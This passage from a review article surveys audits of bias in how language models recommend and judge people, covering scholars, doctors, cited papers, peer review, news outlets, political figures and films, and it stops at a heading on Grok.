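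The models also tended to recommend people with many publications, many citations and long careers. Nobel laureates appeared in about half of Gemma 2's recommendations. The top-five experts frequently ranked above the 78th percentile on every measure of prominence. However, about 100,000 authors in the records rank that high, and the prompt was for the "most influential" experts.

Requests for early-career researchers are a better test of popularity bias, because the user wants less established people. Five of the six models matched the requested career stage more often when asked for senior researchers than when asked for early-career ones. Even the most accurate model got the stage right only a little over half the time.

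More than 80 per cent of the names the models gave in the top-expert, subfield and period tasks matched a real author in the records, although accuracy varied by model. The models had more trouble with added conditions, and fewer than 75 per cent of the people they named for a given decade had been active in it. When asked to support its choices with a paper by each person, Gemma 2 gave every physics education researcher the same identifier, one that did not belong to any real publication.

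In the statistical twins task, the models often responded to the name itself. Given a little-known physicist with a Spanish name, all the Llama models returned people with Latino names. The auditors also tested people who aren't physicists. When they requested a physicist resembling Kamala Harris, the larger Llama 3.1 model's suggestions included women of colour in influential positions in their fields. Only Gemma 2 gave no answer, returning a question about what "twin" meant.

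### What in the request changes the list

In a follow-up from May 2026, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues varied who was asking and what they asked for. They tested 43 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and many smaller open models, in six disciplines from biology to sociology. In each prompt, they told the model it was a PhD student looking for an advisor or a director looking to hire, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa, and asked it for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a subfield. They wrote the prompts in English, German and Spanish, which made 2,160 combinations, and gave each model every combination ten times. Of the 928,800 queries, 86 per cent produced usable answers.

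The researchers then split up the variation in each score to see which settings mattered. If lists of ten names usually score higher on gender parity than single names, for example, the method attributes that part of the variation to list length. It does the same for country, language, role, model and the other settings. The remainder includes chance and combined effects that the method doesn't separate out, such as a country that matters for only one model.

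The table gives the share of variation that the method attributes to three of these factors. The other settings account for the rest of the explained variation.

| Score | List length | Asker's country | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 1% | 0% | 41% | 57% |
| Correct field | 24% | 2% | 6% | 59% |
| Gender parity | 16% | 2% | 4% | 76% |
| Citation parity | 42% | 2% | 5% | 51% |
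| Ethnic diversity | 1% | 24% | 2% | 73% |
| Share from the top third by citations | 0% | 6% | 3% | 88% |

The choice of model had a large effect on whether the answer was usable, but little effect on what kind of people it named. The asker's role and language made almost no difference in any row, so a doctoral student and a director got much the same mix of people, as did people in the same country writing in Spanish and in English.

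The asker's country had its largest effects on where the recommended people worked and on their inferred ethnicity. Lists for askers in Japan averaged 0.02 for ethnic diversity, compared with 0.26 for askers in Germany. The models may simply have recommended researchers in Japan, which could be what a student there wants. The audit counted people based outside the asker's country as errors, even though the prompt gave only the asker's location and didn't specify where the professors should work.

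The lists for Japan also contained the most prominent people, with 40 per cent of those recommended in the top third by citations, compared with 30 per cent for Germany and 19 per cent for Ecuador. The paper suggests that databases may merge the records of researchers whose names look the same in Roman letters, which would inflate their citation counts.

The people recommended had the right seniority 93 per cent of the time when the request was for senior professors, but only 57 per cent when it was for junior ones. The audit defined juniors as people who first published at most ten years ago and seniors as people who first published at least twenty years ago. Anyone in between counted as a miss for both, so some of the misses for junior requests were mid-career researchers rather than senior ones.

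### How the length of a list affects its scores

Asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of people in the correct field by about 42 percentage points. A drop is plausible, since a model may be able to name one suitable person in a subfield but not ten.

The size of the drop is doubtful, however, because the published averages don't fit together. Half the prompts asked for junior professors and half for senior ones, so success rates of 57 and 93 per cent should average about 75, but the overall figure is about 83. The average rate of naming someone in the asker's country is 100 per cent for single-name lists, which is hard to believe when Ecuador's average across all list lengths is only 45 per cent.

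The most likely explanation is that these averages left out lists with no matches. Every remaining single-name list would then automatically score 100 per cent, and the true success rate for junior requests would be below 57 per cent. This problem has less effect on the share in the correct field, which drops from 63 per cent with five names to 50 per cent with ten, so accuracy probably does fall as lists get longer, but by less than 0.42.

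Longer lists had higher parity, but arithmetic alone would produce this. The auditors divided scholars into three equal groups by citations, and parity is one minus half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the list and one third. A list with one name has shares of 1, 0 and 0, so the differences add up to 4/3 and parity is 1/3 regardless of whom the model picks. A list of five names can come much closer to equal thirds.

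The next table compares the models' lists with the average result of drawing names at random from the three groups.

| Names in the list | Citation parity, random draw | Citation parity, models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The models' lists became more representative as they got longer, but the gap between them and a random draw grew. Duplicates may explain some of this gap. They made up more than a fifth of the names in lists of five and ten, which left fewer different people to balance the groups. The higher scores for longer lists therefore don't show that the models choose more fairly when asked for more names.

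### Popularity and more capable models

On average, about 30 per cent of the recommended people were in the top third by citations, slightly less than a random draw would give. By this measure, the models showed no general popularity bias, which is surprising given what Barolo and colleagues found. The share was 35 per cent for requests for senior professors and 25 per cent for requests for junior ones, as one would expect, since citations take time to accumulate.

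The true figure may be higher. About 27 per cent of the recommended names matched nobody in the database, and it is unclear from the paper whether the total includes them. If it does, the share among matched people is about 41 per cent, which would be a modest bias. The models could also favour the most famous people within the top third, which this measure is too coarse to detect.

The prompt and the model together explained only 12 per cent of the variation in this score, or 15 per cent when the auditors ranked people by publications instead. Of the factors they varied, only the asker's country and the requested seniority had much effect on how prominent the recommended people were.

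Repeating a request mostly produced different people. The overlap between answers to an identical prompt averaged 0.12 for single names and 0.05 for lists of ten, where 1 means the same names every time. The specificity of these requests probably explains much of the contrast with Alan Turing, who appeared almost every time. A professor who tries one such prompt and doesn't find her name has learned very little about how often models recommend her.

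More capable models weren't clearly more representative. Larger models and those with a reasoning mode made fewer factual errors, but had no comparable advantage in parity. The correlation between models' total quality and total parity scores was 0.29, too weak to be statistically significant with 43 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the median for quality and below it for parity, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was above the median for both.

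The strongest models on both totals scored only 2.2 to 2.4 out of 4 for parity, which the paper treats as well short of full representativeness. But 4 is not a realistic target, because a third of the prompts asked for a single name, and one name can't score above about 0.34 on parity for citations or publications. Even a random draw would average only about 0.63 on each of those two parts of the total.

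### A study that found no significant skew

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, for 50 important papers and, separately, 50 scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, such as deep learning. More reassuringly, the recommended scholars did not differ significantly from the study's benchmark in gender, race or whether they worked in a developed country, though all three models named somewhat more people from developing countries than the benchmark contained.

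Tian and colleagues' benchmark explains much of the disagreement with the physics audit. They compared the models' lists with 50 prominent scholars in each area, whom they had picked by citations and then screened by hand. Barolo and colleagues compared their lists with everyone who had published in the society's journals. The same list could therefore look skewed by the physics audit's standard and unbiased by Tian and colleagues' standard. Tian and colleagues' result can't show whether the models give less prominent scholars a fair chance.

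The small benchmark also makes differences hard to detect. If five of its 50 scholars were women and a model's list included only two women, the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test. Pooling the four areas helps, but many differences that matter in practice could still go undetected.

The two studies also differed in subject and models. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models they used may have been trained to reduce bias, but they did not test this. The studies disagree less on gender than their conclusions imply, because the average gender shares in physics were also close to those in the reference population.

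The study compared gender, race and country only for scholars, so it can't establish that the recommended papers were free of such skews. According to the abstract, the models favoured papers with higher citation counts, but according to the results section, the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers. Both could be true if the recommended papers were cited more than ordinary papers but less than the benchmark papers, which were chosen largely by citations. The study can't easily settle this because it treated any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed little-known papers from the accepted recommendations.

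### Counts from commercial assistants

Many people who ask for an expert use a commercial assistant with web search, whereas the scholar audits above mostly tested models without it. Companies have published their own counts for commercial assistants, but these are weak evidence because the companies often sell services related to visibility and some disclose little about their methods.

Innovative Human Capital reports that four models all named the same 56 people as experts in information and communications technology, and that 17.9 per cent of them were women. Women make up 28 per cent of the workforce in that field. A random sample of 56 workers would include ten or fewer women about 6 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely but plausible explanation. The workforce is also a questionable comparison group for leading experts. In the same data, women made up at least 28 per cent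 of the academics, journalists and practitioners whom the models named, which suggests that the wording of the request mattered.

Corrales (2026) describes a similar experiment on six AI search platforms in *The Invisible Expert*, a guest post for OtterlyAI, which sells monitoring of brands in AI answers. According to the version on the company's site, LinkedIn accounted for 38 per cent of the citations that pointed to an identifiable person. This may mean that a LinkedIn profile helps people get recommended, or only that LinkedIn has pages for many people.

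*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) is a more carefully documented company study, covering estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. In July 2026, Żatuchin put 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in Warsaw is, to four assistants with web search: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro and Grok 4.5. Each assistant answered every question five times, giving 2,400 answers. The GPT and Gemini versions are newer than those in the scholar audits.

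Only 25.8 per cent of the answers named an individual. The rate was 38 per cent for Grok and 9.3 per cent for Gemini, and much lower for insurance brokers than for the other two trades. These are minimum figures, because the software that looked for names found only about 62 per cent of known mentions when it was checked. An assistant that suggests a firm or asks which Dublin the user means may be more helpful than one that names a stranger, so a low rate isn't necessarily a failure.

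Żatuchin also compiled a list of 939 people in these trades from LinkedIn. The assistants named only 26 of them, and ten of those received about 80 per cent of the mentions. These figures don't measure how concentrated the recommendations were overall, because people on the list accounted for less than 7 per cent of the individuals' names that the software found.

Language seemed to matter more here than in the scholar audit. For nine questions with exact translations, the assistants named someone in 36.7 per cent of English answers and 15.6 per cent of local-language answers. With so few questions, the difference was not statistically significant once Żatuchin accounted for the similarity of repeated answers. The scholar audit's prompts always demanded names, so it could detect whether language changed the kind of people recommended, but not whether an assistant would have volunteered a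 name.

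## How models choose among people whose records they are given

Sometimes users give an assistant the records they want it to judge. A patient may paste in five doctors' profiles and ask which one to book, or an editor may supply a paper and ask how good it is. When a model has to come up with names itself, it may omit someone because it never learned about her, couldn't recall her or preferred someone else, and an auditor can't easily tell which. If the user supplies every candidate, gaps in the model's memory can't explain why it left someone out.

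Invented profiles also make it easier to identify causes, because researchers can vary each attribute independently. Among real doctors, the highly rated ones may tend to charge more or work at famous hospitals, so a tally of real recommendations can't separate the effect of the rating from the effects of the fee and the hospital.

### Choosing a doctor

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) showed seven models profiles of invented family doctors in sets of five. All the doctors were board-certified, nearby and accepting new patients. The researchers randomised the rest of each profile, including the rating, fee and reviews. They also randomised the order of the list and the doctors' names, which signalled a gender and one of five ethnic groups. Each request came from one of three imaginary patients: one new in town, one with a chronic condition and one without insurance.

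The models chose from 3,024 sets and from variants of some of them, such as sets with a different layout, giving 40,068 responses in total. The table shows how much each change in a profile altered the chance that a model would choose it, averaged over all other attributes. Each set has five doctors, so the average chance is 20 per cent.

| Change in the profile | Effect on the chance of selection (percentage points) |
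|---|---|
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +8.1 |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
| Remote appointments available | +2.8 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
| Part of a major university hospital system | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Fee of $140 instead of $90 | −14.5 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
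| Female name instead of male | +2.5 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Fourth on the list instead of first | −3.3 |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 |

A rise in rating from 4.3 to 4.7 helped a doctor almost three times as much as an equal rise from 3.9 to 4.3. The choice format probably explains much of this difference. The model could choose only one doctor, and a doctor rated 4.3 competed with at least one rated 4.7 about four times in five. A small lead in ratings can therefore bring a large share of the recommendations.

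Gillani and Baig also convert the effects into dollars per visit. Raising the fee by $100 lowered the chance of selection by 20.02 points, or about 0.2 points per dollar. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.38 points, so it was worth 31.38 ÷ 0.2002, or about $157. This conversion is rough because the first $50 of the fee increase had a much larger effect than the second. Based on the first $50 alone, the same rating increase would be worth about $109. The value also ranged from $47 for the uninsured patient to $366 for the patient who was new in town.

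By the same method, first place on the list was worth $11 more than the average of the other four places. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last two places, since doctors in second and third did about as well as those in first. A directory that always listed doctors alphabetically could therefore put those at the end at a disadvantage when a patient pasted the list into an assistant. When the doctors were labeled with letters, GPT-4o mini was also less likely to choose option E, wherever it appeared in the list.

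Names affected the models' choices much less than ratings and fees did. Still, the average chance of being chosen was 20 per cent, so a gap of 2.5 percentage points means the models chose women about 13 per cent more often than men. The effects of gender and ethnicity roughly added together, giving Hispanic women an advantage of 5.7 percentage points over White men.

The estimates for ethnic groups are less certain than they look. If only the gender and ethnicity signalled by a name mattered, the models should have chosen different names from the same group about equally often, but one of the study's checks found that they didn't. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames, so a few names favoured for other reasons could have shifted a group's average.

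### Do the results apply to larger models?

Six of the seven models were small open models, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Many patients use larger, newer assistants, which may choose differently.

In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers, one from a country in the Global North and one from a country in the Global South. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the researcher from the South, while two small open models favoured the one from the North. The large models' preference mostly depended on the difference in national income, and was weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich.

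When choosing between career stages, most models favoured PhD candidates, although Claude favoured tenured professors if the request was for the CV. The small models' choices also depended on the order of the options. Someone allocating a scarce resource may reasonably consider need as well as reputation, so these results don't predict whom the same models would recommend as an expert. Forcing a choice also matters, because every model approved every request in a pilot where requests came one at a time.

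Gillani and Baig ran a small pilot on four newer Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These models chose 39 to 43 per cent of the doctors rated 4.7 and at most 1 per cent of those rated 3.9. They were also much more likely to choose doctors with lower fees. The pilot is good evidence that ratings and fees affect newer models' choices too.

The pilot provides much weaker evidence about names. The four models chose 22 to 24 per cent of the women and 16 to 19 per cent of the men. They chose 31 to 36 per cent of doctors with East Asian names, compared with 12 to 19 per cent of those with White names, a gap that the main study did not find. But each model saw only 50 sets, with about 50 doctors from each ethnic group. All four saw the same sets, so their agreement adds little evidence. If the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings or lower fees in those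 sets, all four models would have favoured them for that reason. The researchers also ran the pilot inside Claude Code, a coding tool, with different settings from the main study.

### Stated and actual reasons

After choosing a doctor, each model had to give a reason in one or two sentences. Depending on the model, 57 to 91 per cent of the reasons mentioned the rating and 42 to 56 per cent mentioned the fee. For any model, at most 4 per cent mentioned list position and at most 0.03 per cent mentioned gender or ethnicity.

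A model's stated reason for a choice can leave out gender and still be accurate. The average effect of gender was small, so in most sets a different name would probably not have changed the model's choice. A two-sentence reason also has little room for minor factors. The effect is visible only across thousands of choices, so a patient who asks an assistant why it chose a particular doctor cannot detect it.

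Gillani and Baig conclude that rules requiring models to explain their choices would not have revealed the effects of names. Their data support this, at least for the models tested and for short reasons given after the choice. In a smaller test, requiring the model to write its reason before naming the doctor changed the main effects by at most a few points.

### Choosing papers by the authors' names

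Another experiment found a preference for men. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether the gender of authors' names affects which papers a model recommends citing. For each of 660 articles from 22 fields, it took candidate references from the article's own reference list. It kept the candidates' real titles and abstracts but replaced their authors with invented ones, either all men or all women. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had to choose the ten most relevant papers from pools of 20, 30 or 48.

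The pools were often uneven, for example with five papers by women and fifteen by men. To make the comparison fair, the experiment rotated the names so that every paper took a turn in the minority. The measure of bias is

(m − f) ÷ (m + f)

where m and f are the rates at which the model selected papers under men's and women's names, adjusted for how often each appeared. Positive values favour men and negative values favour women.

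| Model | Pools with mostly men | Pools with mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.020 | −0.021 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.016 | −0.030 |

GPT-4o favoured men in both kinds of pool. A value of 0.031 means it selected papers under men's names about 6 per cent more often than papers under women's names. The two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority, and GPT-4o mini showed no significant bias in most conditions. The biases were larger in larger pools. Telling GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet not to favour men or the majority made little difference.

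When half the papers had women's names and half had men's, no model showed a significant bias. If GPT-4o simply favored male names, it should have done so in this even pool too. The make-up of the pool seems to matter, but the experiment does not show why.

It may also explain part of the disagreement with the doctor study, where the sets had equal numbers of women and men on average. That study is therefore most comparable to the even pools, in which men also had no significant advantage. On the table's scale, the doctor study's preference for women would be about −0.06, larger in magnitude than any value in the table.

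The task may matter too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan asked models whether to invite job applicants for a phone interview, using pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and White names by 2.12. Of the twelve later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap. None of the thirteen later models tested for racial bias significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

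The doctor study fits this pattern. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models away from the preferences in their training text, sometimes too far, and later brought some of them closer to neutral. This explanation is plausible, but they studied only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

If post-training is responsible, it may have affected explicit decisions about people more than decisions about papers, where the authors' names are a minor detail. GPT-4o could then favour men's papers without favouring male job applicants or doctors. This is a guess, because GPT-4o was not in the doctor study. GPT-4o mini was in both studies, but it showed little bias when choosing references. A better test would give the same models both tasks, with the same names and proportions.

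### Prestige in AI peer review

Researchers can also test the effect of reputation by asking models to review the same paper with different names or institutions attached. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues did this with 330 economics papers and four models in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025). They presented each paper anonymously, under the names of ten top economists, under ten invented names, and under six universities.

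On a six-point scale, GPT-4o mini rated papers about 0.39 points higher under the names of top male economists than without names. That was more than the gap between its ratings of papers from journals ranked in the top 25 and those ranked 51 to 75. Gemma and Llama also favoured famous names, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All four gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard. Invented names made no significant difference, so the effect of famous names didn't come from simply having a name on the paper.

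The three models that favoured famous names also rated papers lower under top women's names than under top men's. This could be gender bias, or the men may have been more famous than the women. The absence of a gap between invented male and female names would fit the second explanation.

Newer models can respond to a description of someone's reputation even without a name. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, with the author described either as less established or as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. The second description raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, including 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5. The scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so a rise of 0.5 is equivalent to moving one paper in four up a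 step.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports averages of both 0.32 and 0.18 points for what appears to be the same combination of prompt and text. But the gap was positive in every version of the test.

Little of the effect of an author's record comes from the models using it to guess the quality of text they haven't seen. A reviewer who sees only part of a paper might reasonably do this, much as Merton thought scientists used names to decide what to read, but the effect should then shrink as the reviewer sees more of the paper. The gap averaged 0.39 points when the models saw only the abstract, 0.32 when they also saw the introduction, and 0.32 when they saw the whole main text.

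Well-known institutions also often help, but usually not by much. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones, using 252 papers and nine models. For papers that the conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini gave the version from the higher-ranked university a better rating in 15 per cent of comparisons, a worse one in 6 per cent and the same one in the rest. An author with 100 publications at top venues also got higher ratings than one with none in at least a fifth of comparisons, and the reverse was rare.

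Many of the ties hid a preference. A model shows the user one score but also assigns probabilities to the others, and the average of all the scores, weighted by probability, is a finer measure. Ministral 8B's visible scores for accepted papers tied in 94 per cent of comparisons. On the finer measure, it favoured the stronger university in 69 per cent and the weaker one in 27 per cent. Even a hundredth of a point counts as a difference, so these percentages indicate how consistently the model favoured the stronger university, not by how much.

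Some of these models openly gave affiliation as a reason, unlike the models in the doctor study, which did not openly cite gender. One review read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Another flagged the University of Lagos for "potential resource constraints". A developer could find such cases by reading the reviews, but would miss a preference too small to change the score.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini as an editor and as a reviewer of papers from the physical, biological and social sciences. When the author was at one of two little-known state universities instead of Harvard or Stanford, the model scored quality about 1 per cent lower as editor and 0.6 per cent lower as reviewer. Its rejection rate as reviewer rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, but this difference was only just statistically significant. The 402,500 responses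 covered only ten papers, all already published in a leading journal, and prestige might matter more for papers closer to rejection.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that authors' affiliations had no effect on the scores two open models gave to 165 ICLR papers. One model's average score was 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with none, and the other's averages were just as close. However, both models gave almost every paper a similar score, good or bad, which left little room for favouritism to show. They gave averages of 7.0 to 8.1 to groups of papers that human reviewers had scored between 3.4 and 6.8. Without special instructions, they also found only 12 per cent of the errors that Alharbi had planted.

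Human reviewers favour famous authors too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers assessed a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Reviewers recommended rejection in 22.6 per cent of cases when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2 per cent when they saw no name and 65.4 per cent when they saw only the little-known researcher's name.

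The human and AI results aren't directly comparable, so they can't show whether models amplify the human bias. Zhao and colleagues estimate that posting a preprint before review, which lets reviewers look up the authors, added 0.06 to 0.19 points to the advantage of the most reputable institutions at ICLR. That is less than the effect in most of their AI tests, but the models were told the author's reputation, whereas the human reviewers might never have looked it up.

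Hiding authors' identities is the obvious remedy, but it may require more than removing their names. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o mini still identified who had written six of them. It had no internet access, but its training text had included earlier versions of the papers or news about them. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts to stop it from identifying the authors.

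## Judgements of trustworthiness and talent

Users also ask assistants whether a journalist is honest, or which young novelist has the most talent. The answers are harder to audit than recommendations of physicists, which can be checked against a publication database. No such record exists for honesty or talent, so auditors can only compare the model's judgement with someone else's. Researchers have therefore mostly studied things that people have already rated, such as news outlets, or compared different models' judgements with one another.

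A model's favourable judgement of someone can have at least three sources. The training text may mention the person very often, or it may describe them warmly, regardless of how often it mentions them. The developer may also have shaped the answer through post-training or the system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in a day, but has much less control over what people have written about someone for decades.

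### Credibility ratings of news sources

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from 0 to 1. The models were given only the web address, such as reuters.com, so their ratings depended on what they had learned in training. They could answer −1 if they had no information about a site. The researchers compared the models' ratings with a list that combines six existing sets of ratings, most of them by professional fact-checkers.

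The models agreed with each other (average rank correlation 0.79) much more than with the experts (0.50). A user who checks one assistant's verdict with a second assistant therefore gets weaker confirmation than it seems. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training text, much of which overlaps between companies. GPT-4o, for example, gave Reuters a perfect score partly for its reputation, describing it as "widely respected in the journalism community".

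All the models rated fewer of the less visited sites, but a site's popularity had no clear effect on how well its rating matched the experts' view. Within each company's range, the larger models declined to rate sites more often and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same difference between large and small models when they asked about the country's 20 most popular outlets. A large model may therefore have too little information to rate even one of a country's best-known outlets.

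In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) found much closer agreement with experts. They had three open models rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, then compared these ratings with those from the fact-checking site Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys of the public. The table gives the correlations for the credibility of the American outlets.

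| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

For German outlets, the models' correlations with the experts were higher still, at 0.86 to 0.93. The correlations with the American public are imprecise, because with 27 outlets chance could easily produce a value of 0.3 in either direction. The paper marks the −0.24 for Llama and Republicans as statistically significant, probably because repeated answers about the same outlet were counted as separate evidence.

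The models' close match with experts may partly reflect memory of expert ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another ratings site, in 1.8 per cent of the reasons it gave, and Llama did so in only a handful of its reasons. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that both models had seen expert ratings in training. A high correlation may therefore mean only that a model has learned one organisation's standard. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), another study that used Media Bias/Fact Check, describes the site's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and does not treat them as the truth about any outlet.

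Relative to expert ratings, seven of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study also rated left-leaning American outlets higher than right-leaning ones. Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that models may seem left-leaning because they follow experts, whose ratings are closer to those of left-leaning readers. This may explain their own results, but it can't easily explain the liberal tilt in the other study, because Yang and Menczer first subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating.

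The tilt was also easy to change. When Yang and Menczer added a line to the system prompt telling the models they identified as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. An operator or user can therefore change a model's verdict on someone's credibility without retraining it.

### Verdicts on political figures

An assistant can convey an opinion of someone without being asked for one. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, measured this for 3,991 politically relevant people, all with Wikipedia summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations. They tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East in whichever of these languages each model supported.

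In each test, a model first received a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read its own description and judged how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The initial request resembles ordinary use and avoids asking directly for opinions, which tends to produce answers that change with the wording of the question.

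The verdicts varied with the language of the answer and the model's maker. American models answering in English gave more favourable verdicts on Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models answering in Russian were relatively positive about people sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union.

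Buyl and colleagues labelled each person with political tags, such as support for the European Union or for free markets. They then averaged the scores for each tag and found the single dimension along which the averages varied most. This dimension ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end.

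Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, so the politics of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, do not easily explain the difference. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so the contrast may not hold for these companies' other models.

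Models, not human readers, scored the descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the scoring rather than the descriptions themselves. Two models might describe a politician equally warmly, but one might rate its own description as neutral while the other rates its own as positive. Having one model or a panel of people score all the descriptions would settle this.

Fame is a poor explanation for these results, because the models were describing the same people. A Chinese dissident may appear less often in Chinese text than in English text, but that should make a model's description of her less detailed, not more negative. When one model evaluates a person differently in two languages, a likely cause is the tone of the text available in each language, although a developer can also tune languages separately. When two companies' models differ in the same language, the cause could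 be the text each company selected or the tuning it did afterwards. Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

### Films and musicians

There is less research on talent, and the most careful measurements of popularity bias concern films rather than the people who make them. For *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024), the Amazon researchers Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel gave four early models from OpenAI and Anthropic a user's viewing history and asked for ten more films. They compared the results with those of conventional recommender systems, which look for films that similar users watched or films with similar audiences.

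The study judged popularity against each user's own taste. The measure is

Popularity bias = average log popularity of the recommended films − average log popularity of the films the user had watched

where a film's popularity is the number of ratings it had received. A score of zero means that the recommended films are about as popular as the user's usual choices. The logarithm stops a few blockbusters from dominating the average. The table converts the scores into ratios, so 2 means that the recommended films were typically twice as popular as those in the user's history. A hit means that at least one of the ten films was among those the user had watched but the researchers had held back.

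| Recommender | Popularity relative to the user's history | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| Films with similar audiences | 2.6 | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| Films that similar users watched | 1.9 | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 1.8 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.4% |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.1% |

Three of the four models had less popularity bias than either conventional system, although one might expect more from models trained on text full of popular films. Their recommendations were also far less accurate, but the conventional systems had an advantage because they could use all the other users' viewing records.

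The result also depends on what the recommendations are compared with. GPT-4's recommendations were only 1.5 times as popular as the films a user usually watches, but roughly 80 times as popular as films drawn at random from the catalogue. The two figures differ because users mostly watch well-known films. The second comparison matters more to an unknown director.

When the researchers asked the models for niche films and no blockbusters, GPT-4's recommendations became less than half as popular as the user's usual films. Its hit rate fell from 8.1 to 0.5 per cent. A fall was likely even if the suggestions were good, because only films the user had already found counted as hits, and most of those were well known.

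In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT and Mixtral for "Top 100" lists of musicians in various categories and recorded the artists' countries of origin. The lists strongly favoured Western countries. In a second experiment, the models rated countries' musical cultures numerically and again favoured Western ones. Kruspe notes that such a bias can come from how often the training text covers a region and from the value judgements in that text. Because both experiments found a preference for Western countries, they can't establish how much each source contributes. Neither experiment measured gender, so they provide no evidence on whether models under-recommend women musicians.

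### Grok and Elon Musk

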